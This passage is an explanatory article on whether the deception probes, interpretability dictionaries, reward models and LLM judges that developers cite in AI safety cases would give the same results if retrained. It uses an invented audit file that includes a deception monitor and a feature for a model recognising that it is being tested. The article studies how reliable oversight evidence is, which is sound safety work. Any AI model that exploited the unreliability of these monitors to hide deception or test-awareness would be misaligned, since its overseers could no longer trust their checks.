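# Reproducibility requirements for probes, dictionaries, reward models and evaluation judges cited in AI safety cases and audit files

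## What is a learned artefact, and what would it mean for one to replicate?

A learned artefact is a component that a developer trains and then uses to produce evidence about an AI system's safety. Four kinds are common: probes, which read a model's internal activity; dictionaries, which split that activity into parts that people can label; reward models, which score answers; and judges, which grade them. A probe can be as small as a few thousand numbers, while a judge is often a large language model.

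Developers cite the outputs of learned artefacts, such as probes and reward models, when they argue that a model is safe to release. But training is partly random, so a developer who trains the same kind of probe twice on the same data gets two somewhat different probes, and the second may not support the same safety claim as the first. Reviewers have no settled standard for how much difference to tolerate.

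A recipe is the data, code, architecture and settings used to produce an artefact, excluding the random choices. A seed is the number that fixes those choices, so a program started from the same seed draws the same "random" numbers. Retraining means running the same recipe again with a different seed.

### Safety cases and audit files

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other hazardous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the most capable AI models. In this version, a developer states objectives, argues that the system meets them, supplies evidence for the argument and defines the scope within which it holds. The paper's illustrative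 objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people below one in ten million.

The core of the format is the chain from claim to argument to evidence. The claim might be that a model does not deceive its users, and the evidence might be a probe's readings on a few thousand answers. The argument explains why those readings bear on the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published cyber-attack example for attaching evidence directly to a claim with no argument in between, a gap that is easy to overlook when the evidence comes from a learned artefact. A probe's failure to find deception supports the claim that there was none only if the probe would have detected it. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the general point that when a search finds no danger, a positive argument is needed that the search was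 reliable. A further question, especially pressing if the developer plans to retrain the probe for the next version of the model, is whether the probe's reliability comes from its training recipe or from one lucky training run.

An audit file is the set of records that an outside reviewer uses to check a claim and the work behind it, whereas a safety case is written by the developer to persuade. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the evidence for a capability evaluation includes the method, the results and the evaluation script, which are part of what an audit file needs. For a learned artefact, the records must also cover how the artefact was produced.

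### The four artefacts and an invented file

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes text. For a deception probe, the activations come from answers that someone has labelled honest or deceptive. The simplest version computes *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the activation, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The probe flags an answer when *p* passes a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of deceptive answers it fails to flag, and a developer can cite that rate to claim that a monitor would catch most deception in use.

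Training a dictionary requires no labels. The usual method, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list. An encoder turns *x* into feature strengths *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d. Training minimises the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus, in the classic version, a penalty on the total strength of *f*, which pushes most strengths to zero. Each column of *W*_d is a direction in activation space, called a feature. After training, a person or another model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. Dictionaries support claims about a model's internal workings, such as whether it represents that it is being tested.

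A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, with the rater's preferred answer marked in each pair. It gives every answer a score *r*. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Developers then use the scores to train the main model, and can cite the reward model as evidence that this training discouraged harm.

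A judge is a language model that grades outputs in an evaluation. Some developers fine-tune one for the task, but many simply write a prompt that sets out what to look for. In that case somebody else trained the model, and the evaluator's recipe is a model version, a prompt and some settings. The result is usually a rate. For example, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, filtered references to an animal out of the training text of small "student" models, then had a larger model read a sample of what had passed the filter. The judge flagged 0.29% of the passages from students whose teacher model favoured the animal and 0.09% of those from control runs without that preference, so nearly a third of the first rate would have appeared anyway.

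The example from here on is an invented audit file, submitted by a developer that wants to release a language model. It contains the following entries, one of each kind.

| Entry | Artefact | Reported result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception probe | Misses 80 of 2,000 deceptive test answers (4%) | The monitor misses fewer than 5% of deceptive answers |
| 2 | Dictionary feature labelled "awareness of being tested" | Active in 3% of safety-test transcripts | The model's good behaviour in tests does not depend on recognising them |
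| 3 | Reward model | Scores the harmful answer lower in 1,940 of 2,000 test pairs (97%) | Training with this model penalised harmful answers |
| 4 | Judge | Labels 80 of 10,000 answers harmful (0.8%) | The harmful-answer rate is below the developer's limit of 1% |

The limits in entries 1 and 4 are deliberately close to the reported figures. Both test sets are large enough that chance in the selection of test items does not by itself overturn the claim. The 95% intervals run from 3.2% to 4.95% for the probe and from 0.64% to 0.99% for the judge. But these intervals treat the probe and the judge as fixed, so they don't show what figures a second probe or another judge would have produced.

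### Where the variation comes from

A seed controls the random starting weights and the random order of the training data. For a plain linear probe, the starting weights hardly matter if training runs to completion, because the problem (with the usual penalty on large weights) has a single best solution. Dictionaries and reward models aren't guaranteed to have one, so their starting weights can matter even when training runs to completion.

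Data collection is a source of variation that the seed does not control. A developer records activations on only some conversations and collects preferences on only some questions, and another sample would have given a different training set. People supply many of the labels, and a second group of raters would disagree with the first on some of them. Hardware adds noise because the same sum can come out slightly differently from one run to the next. Language models usually pick each word by a random draw, so the answers under test and the judge's verdicts on them can change without any retraining.

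Strict retraining changes only the seed and keeps the same data sample and labels. The spread between retrainings therefore probably understates how much results would vary if another team used its own data. The understatement could be large for entry 3, which depends entirely on the choices of a particular set of raters.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, separated the two sources of variation that a seed does control, the starting weights and the data order. They trained language models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (word pieces), with five runs per condition, and measured the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Either source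 alone therefore gave nearly the whole spread. If their effects had been independent and additive, the variances would have summed and the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105.

Five runs are too few to establish that pattern firmly. The 95% interval for a standard deviation from five values runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which is wide enough to cover all the differences between the three conditions. But the finding agrees with earlier work. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, conclude from previous studies that sources of randomness have similar effects, and that these effects do not add up. A developer who fixes the starting weights but lets the data order vary will therefore probably gain little stability.

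A standard deviation of 0.008 is small relative to a loss of about 3.6, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a still smaller one, 0.0027, for five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model trained on far more data. But when Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of three runs, the loss fell to just below 3.43, an improvement about twenty times the standard deviation between single runs. Averaging identical models would not lower the loss, so runs with almost the same loss must have been making different predictions.

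The gap can be much wider on tasks that the training data did not cover. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models that differed only in seed, on an artificial world of cities and distances. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then taught each model a new task about angles and tested it on combinations of cities absent from that training. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they paired the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others, a run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights would do with another data order nor how its data order would do with other weights. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a milder effect, in which starting weights and data order each shifted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs but not on familiar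 ones. These experiments concern whole language models, mostly small ones, and an artefact such as a linear probe may vary far less. But they show that a stable average score on familiar data is weak evidence of stable behaviour on unfamiliar data, where many safety claims apply.

Fixing every seed does not remove the variation between training runs either. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier 16 times with the same data, seeds, software and GPU model. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% for a single class, camels. These percentages for camels match 8 and 19 correct out of 21, so the class was probably tiny, and accuracy varies more for tiny classes. The same caution applies to safety evidence, where the behaviour of interest is often rare and overall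 accuracy can hide changes in it. In an accompanying survey, 84% of 901 researchers and practitioners were unaware or unsure that such variation existed.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and software libraries may also switch to whichever method of calculation is fastest at the time. Thousands of training steps then amplify the discrepancies. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), one such parallel addition was the only source of variation across 1,000 short training runs, and no two of the resulting models had the same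 weights. Summers and Dinneen found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that noise from low-level libraries can make models differ as much as new starting weights do.

Developers can suppress this noise, though this slows training, and Kim and colleagues ran most of their training in a mode in which the same seed gives bit-for-bit identical results. That guarantee often fails when the hardware changes. Tang and colleagues retrained a public 160-million-parameter model with its original starting weights, data order and version of the training code, but on eight processors where the original team had used 32. They measured how readily a preference passed from one model to the other. By that measure, the rerun resembled the original only about as much as models that had seen the data in a different order. Recorded seeds also need to be checked. Tang and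 colleagues found that three public models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had continued from the same ones because something had reset the weights after the first step.

### Weights, verdicts and conclusions

Suppose the fictional developer retrains the deception probe from entry 1 and asks whether the new probe is "the same" as the old one. The two could match in their weights, in how they classify given answers, or in the conclusion they support.

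Identical weights are the strictest test of replication, but often an irrelevant one. Doubling *w* and *b* in a linear probe with a probability threshold of 0.5 doesn't change any of its verdicts. Reordering a dictionary's features changes the matrix but not the features themselves, and adding ten to every score from a reward model leaves its preferences unchanged. Exact identity matters for the narrower purpose of confirming that the artefact in the file is the one the developer tested. Even then, the verdicts may not repeat, because a judge that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on the same input, and small numerical effects at serving time can change the result in a borderline case.

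Verdicts are the artefact's outputs on particular inputs, such as whether an answer is flagged, whether a feature is active, which of two answers ranks higher, or whether a text is harmful. The retrained probe might again miss 80 of the 2,000 deceptive answers, either the same 80 or 80 entirely different ones. In both cases the miss rate is 4% and the claim in entry 1 stands. But the difference matters to anyone relying on a single verdict, such as an investigator who wants to know whether the model was deceptive in one conversation. If the misses are all different, the verdict on a borderline conversation depends heavily on the seed.

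A claim can also fail when the two probes agree closely. If the retrained probe misses the same 80 answers and 25 more, the probes agree on 98.75% of the deceptive answers, but the miss rate is 5.25% and the claim fails. Agreement between artefacts and survival of a conclusion are separate measurements, and reporting one does not report the other. Agreement on familiar inputs is also a poor guide to agreement on unfamiliar ones when many different artefacts fit the training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification.

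*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) draws a closely related distinction for experiments in general. An experiment is "outcome reproducible" if a second run yields the same outputs, "analysis reproducible" if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and "interpretation reproducible" if only the conclusion is the same. A classifier's outputs are the labels it assigns, so Gundersen's outcomes correspond to verdicts. Requiring identical weights would be a stricter grade, which the scheme does not include. Entry 1 needs only the weakest grade, interpretation reproducibility, because its claim is about a rate and a limit.

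### A confused vocabulary

Research bodies have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting and sometimes opposite senses. In one tradition, which Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) traces to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, reproducing a result means running the same software on the same data, and replicating it means writing new software from the published description. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, used the words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A "Results Replicated" badge from early May 2020 therefore means that an independent group obtained the result with the authors' own materials, while one from June means that the group built everything itself.

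Measurement science defines repeatability as the spread of results when one laboratory repeats a measurement under constant conditions, and reproducibility as the spread when different laboratories use the same method. Plesser quotes the textbook relation *s*_R² = *s*_r² + *s*_L², in which the reproducibility variance equals the repeatability variance plus the variance between laboratories. The same decomposition suits learned artefacts if retrainings take the place of laboratories. Some of the spread comes from running one artefact repeatedly on the same input, and the rest comes from differences between retrained artefacts.

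From here on, repeatability means that the same artefact gives the same output on the same input. Reproducibility means that an artefact retrained from the same recipe supports the same conclusion. Replication means that another team reaches that conclusion with its own data or code. This departs from Gundersen, who treats reproducibility and replication as the same thing and requires independent investigators for it. The narrower sense of reproducibility is useful because a developer can test it before involving outside investigators.

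A reproducible artefact may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what its label says. Gundersen observes that repeating an experiment makes people more confident in its result, but that only new and different experiments add evidence for the hypothesis behind it. Suppose the deceptive answers in the probe's training set all happened to be about money. The probe might then learn to detect talk of money. If it did, every probe retrained on that data would learn the same thing and have the same low miss rate on a test set from the same source, so entry 1 would be fully reproducible even though it was wrong.

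## Do dictionaries trained on the same activations find the same features?

Entry 2 of the invented audit file depends on one feature, labelled "awareness of being tested", in one dictionary. If the developer retrained the dictionary, the new one might contain almost the same feature, several narrower ones or nothing similar. In published results, the share of features that reliably recur under other seeds ranges from under 5% to over 80%, depending on the recipe.

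### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation *x* as *x̂*, a sum of feature directions weighted by the feature strengths *f*. In the classic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, averaged over many activations:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The constant α sets the size of the penalty. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Without that constraint, training could halve the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would reduce the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

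Many recent dictionaries replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A TopK dictionary keeps the *k* largest strengths for each activation, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. With *k* = 64, it rebuilds each activation from at most 64 of perhaps 16,384 directions. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations rather than to each one, while JumpReLU has no limit and learns a separate threshold for each feature.

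Whichever version a developer uses, the starting weights matter because the loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change in the weights would improve.

### Deciding whether two features match

Two dictionaries can hold identical features in a different order, so any comparison has to begin by pairing up their features. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine between two decoder directions, which equals their dot product when both have length one. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The studies described here count a pair as a match when the cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

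A match at the 0.7 cosine threshold is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, put the average absolute cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions at about 0.035. But the threshold is fairly loose, because at 0.7 one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

The pairing rule can matter too. Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, have three features each, with these invented cosines:

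| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in A with the most similar feature in B, even if several features in A share a partner. A1 and A2 both match B1, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.80, but A3's best match has a similarity of only 0.30, so two of A's three features recur. One-to-one matching uses the standard Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.65. Only A1–B1 passes the threshold, so one feature in three recurs. The two rules give different results because B has one feature where A has two, which researchers call feature splitting.

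In practice, the choice between nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applied both rules to the same dictionaries, and the resulting sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. Nearest-neighbour matching needs far less time and memory. EleutherAI, an open research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on dictionaries with 131,000 features.

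A more serious problem for entry 2 is that decoder directions may be the wrong thing to compare. A feature's decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction, but entry 2 reports how often the feature is active, which depends on the encoder. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

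Those extremes are mathematical constructions, and real dictionaries seem to agree more closely. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the features that matched across runs on a small language model. The activation strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-best candidate. Matched features may still differ in their effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore suggests reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine and how many pass a test of that effect. In the image model it studied, a larger share passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

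### How many features recur

The best-known figures come from Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They used a strict definition, counting a feature as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm produced the same pair when run on the encoder directions and on the decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%.

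The share of unmatched features fell only slowly with more runs. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many runs a developer added.

Overlap depended heavily on the training recipe. It fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the quota *k*, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with the classic penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. An auditor who compared dictionaries within such a collection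 could easily mistake overlap caused by the shared seed for reproducibility.

Gerasimov and colleagues moved from pairs of dictionaries to individual features. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and *k* = 64, on a billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. For each feature *i* in one dictionary, they defined the reappearance probability *p*ᵢ as the chance that a new run contains a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If *X*ᵢ of the *N* other runs contain one, the estimate is

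*p̂*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ / *N*

With *N* = 95 runs, a feature that recurs in 60 has an estimate of 0.63. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (here, 91 or more runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). The average estimate was about 0.75, but relatively few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

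They then repeated the measurement for other types of dictionary at the same layer. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Type | Active features per activation | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
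| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable dictionaries give the poorest reconstructions, but greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

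Results for other models and layers were less consistent. In Gemma 2 2B, between 0.5% and 4.2% of features were unstable. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 features to 65,536, but at layer 4 of GPT-2 the same increase lowered it from 21.9% to 8.8%. Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries agree less therefore does not hold in general.

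Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. In the main GPT-2 setting, Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly.

Published stability figures can differ widely even for the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries at layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds. After a billion tokens, 64% of features had a match in both other runs when *k* was 64, but only 3.4% did when *k* was 256, where nearly four fifths of the features had almost stopped being active. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer and three seeds, but with twice as many features and a different training set-up. Under 10% of their features passed the threshold on decoder directions at every quota from 40 to 320. A developer therefore has to measure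 stability using its own training recipe and can't rely on a figure from a published study, even one of the same model.

A harder test may also be needed, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match. Retraining with a new data order as well as new starting weights could give lower figures.

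### Good reconstruction is not evidence of recurring features

Developers often report how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, because the measurement needs only one run. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that reconstruction quality is little evidence of which features a dictionary has learned. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. Among other things, they measured how well the language model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the real activation, on a scale where 1 means no loss of quality. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the average gap from the reference was 0.007 at 5 million tokens and 0.002 at 25 million.

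The features converged much more slowly. By Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2.2% of its features with the reference. The share rose to 16.9% at 25 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million. It was higher for ReLU dictionaries, rising from 28.4% to 47.3%, and lower for BatchTopK dictionaries on the larger Qwen3-8B, rising from 1.1% to 18.2%.

The small dictionaries were still related to the reference. Even at 5 million tokens on Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of BatchTopK features. But the features in most of those pairs pointed in fairly different directions, and their labels could differ too. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU features, the small dictionary's feature was labeled as being about medical topics, and its partner as being about mathematical expressions and code.

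Each of these percentages compares a small training run with a large one, so they should not be read as agreement between seeds. A test of seeds would compare two runs of the same size. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features occupy the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 features, that would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights. If they did share starting weights, two runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

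Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge on the same features, provided that training gets close to the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features up to reordering. The second condition is called identifiability. The experiments with different seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

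### What the unstable features are

A developer could ignore unstable features if they were noise. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting features and measuring the effect on the variance explained and on GPT-2's ability to predict the next token. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so to make the comparison fair, they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features barely reduced either measure, whereas deleting the stable ones clearly reduced both.

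Unstable features tend to respond to the surface form of words, such as a particular prefix. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Explanations of stable features more often mentioned phrases or the role that words play in a sentence. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

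These results are reassuring about a dictionary as a whole but much less so about entry 2. The deletion test measures average damage over ordinary web text, which rarely leads a model to represent that it is being tested. A feature could determine the results of a few safety tests and still have almost no effect on that average.

A direction may also fail to recur because the new dictionary covers the same region of activation space with different directions. Similarly, a map can use north and east as its axes, or northeast and northwest, and locate every point equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. The subspace that captured most of the variation in one run's unstable directions also accurately captured the unstable directions of other runs, even though few individual directions recurred. However, by the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions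 spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so we learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies in the shared region.

To check that this mechanism can produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK dictionaries with different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly every time. The directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces that different runs learned for the plane were more similar than chance would predict. The experiment shows that crowding many directions into few dimensions is enough to make features unstable. They acknowledge that it does not show that every unstable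 feature in a real model arises this way.

### A convincing label is not enough

The label in entry 2 probably comes from an explanation that a language model wrote. To test such an explanation, a model uses it to predict which other passages will activate the feature, and the detection score is the accuracy of these predictions. A high score looks like good evidence that the feature is real.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control that undermines this inference. They trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but explanations could still reach high detection scores. One likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so a feature can track a word or word fragment well enough for someone to describe it.

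Paulo and Belrose found well-explained features without counterparts in trained models too. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Features that recur in more runs do have higher scores on average, but the score in entry 2 can't replace retraining.

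### Making dictionaries more stable

The most promising remedy combines several runs without changing the training method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from independent dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They built a new dictionary of 16,384 features from those that recurred most often and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. On standard benchmarks, it was slightly better at isolating known concepts in single features and slightly worse at targeted edits of what the model represents.

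Pooling takes more compute because the developer must train several dictionaries to obtain one, although a modest number seems to be enough. By design, it also discards features that rarely recur across those dictionaries. That suits a general-purpose dictionary, but it might remove a rare safety-relevant feature that the developer is looking for. The benefit is also partly temporary, since some of the selected features drifted towards lower reappearance probabilities during the final training.

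Another option, which takes less compute, is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added the term λ(‖*W*ₑ‖² + ‖*W*_d‖²) to the loss of TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that met the strict definition across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with *k* = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still in use. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. They sampled 300 of the features still in use, and 115 received no valid explanation. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, which a developer could get by choosing a smaller size at the start.

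Other methods restrict what the dictionary can learn. Archetypal dictionaries tie each direction to typical examples from the training data. Their inventors tested them on image models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text, they could not get competitive reconstructions. Ordered dictionaries require the first few features to give a usable reconstruction by themselves, then the first few dozen, and so on, which removes much of the freedom to rearrange them. HierarchicalTopK in the table above works in a similar way and cut the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while lowering the variance explained from 89.2% to 87.6%. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This reduced instability too, but made reconstruction substantially worse.

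Some remedies weaken the evidence they are meant to provide. Jedryszek and Crook describe an earlier method that trains several dictionaries in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Part of any agreement between these dictionaries comes from the training objective and can't count as independent confirmation. A developer could achieve perfect reproducibility by choosing all the directions in advance, but would learn nothing about the model. Developers who stabilise a dictionary still have to show that its features are valid.

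A developer with only one run can still estimate which features are likely to recur. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The classifier does not cover features that recur in some runs but not others, and its accuracy fell to about 70% when they fitted it early in training and applied it much later. It could help a developer choose which features to investigate, but it is too unreliable to establish that the feature in entry 2 would recur.

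### Failure, or a choice between equally good descriptions?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete inventory of the model's features. They present their results as evidence against researchers' earlier hope that a dictionary would list all the features a model uses, so that someone could check the list for dangerous ones. A claim that no dangerous feature exists needs something close to a complete inventory, so instability is a failure for that purpose.

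*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, advises treating a dictionary's features as one valid approximate description among several. It gives a theoretical reason to expect more than one. Classical results guarantee that training can recover a unique set of directions when those directions are nearly perpendicular, but directions in a large language model probably overlap too much for the guarantee to apply. On this view, two dictionaries with different features may both be accurate.

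The shared subspaces and the artificial example support this view, at least for GPT-2. But it doesn't solve the problem with entry 2, because if several descriptions are equally good, the label "awareness of being tested" and the figure of 3% belong to only one of them. A retrained dictionary might have no such feature, but have one for coding tests, active in 2% of transcripts, and another for staged moral dilemmas, active in 4%. Both dictionaries could reconstruct the activations equally well, yet the file would contain different numbers for the same model and perhaps suggest a different conclusion. Claims about a whole region of activation space, such as the effect of removing it, are more likely to hold after retraining than claims about any one direction within it.

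### What the invented file may say about its feature

A developer with only one dictionary can say that it contains a feature that is most active on passages about tests, and that this feature was active in 3% of the safety-test transcripts. These are facts about that one dictionary, and they do not show that the model recognised 3% of the tests as tests.

The true figure could be much higher, because features sometimes miss cases that their labels cover. Barez and colleagues describe an example of this problem, called absorption, in which a feature for words starting with "S" stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. A general feature for tests could be inactive on coding tests for the same reason, and every retrained dictionary might have the same gap.

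To show that a feature does not depend on a single training run, the developer should retrain the dictionary several times, varying both the data order and the starting weights, and search each new one for a feature with a similar direction that is active on the same transcripts. If nine of ten new dictionaries contain such a feature, and its rate of activity ranges from 2% to 5%, the developer may report that the training recipe usually produces it. The report should include that range and a confidence bound on the reappearance rate, which is wide for so few runs. If only two of the ten contain a counterpart, the developer should present the feature as a lead and not base a safety claim on it.

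Recurrence would not establish the claim in entry 2 that good behaviour in tests does not depend on recognising them. This is a causal claim, so the developer would have to remove the feature from the model's activations during the tests and see whether behaviour changes. If behaviour gets worse, and also gets worse when the feature's counterparts from other runs are removed, the claim is probably false. If behaviour stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because other features may carry the same information. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable than a dictionary for a single concept chosen in advance. For entry 2, this would mean training a probe on labelled examples of the model recognising a test.

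## Does a retrained probe give the same verdicts?

A linear probe retrained with a new seed usually gives nearly the same verdicts. More complex probes vary more, and any probe can change substantially when the developer alters the training data, the layer or the prompts used to produce the training examples. A test that varies only the seed can therefore make the deception probe in entry 1 of the invented file look more dependable than it is.

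### Why the seed has little effect on a linear probe

For a linear probe, *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

*J* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + (α/2)‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over *N* labelled answers, with *y* = 1 for a deceptive answer and *y* = 0 for an honest one. The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of that penalty.

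This function is convex, so it has no separate local minima where different runs could settle, and the penalty makes its minimum unique. The starting weights therefore hardly matter once training runs to completion. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, train very close to completion, stopping only when every component of the function's gradient is below one millionth.

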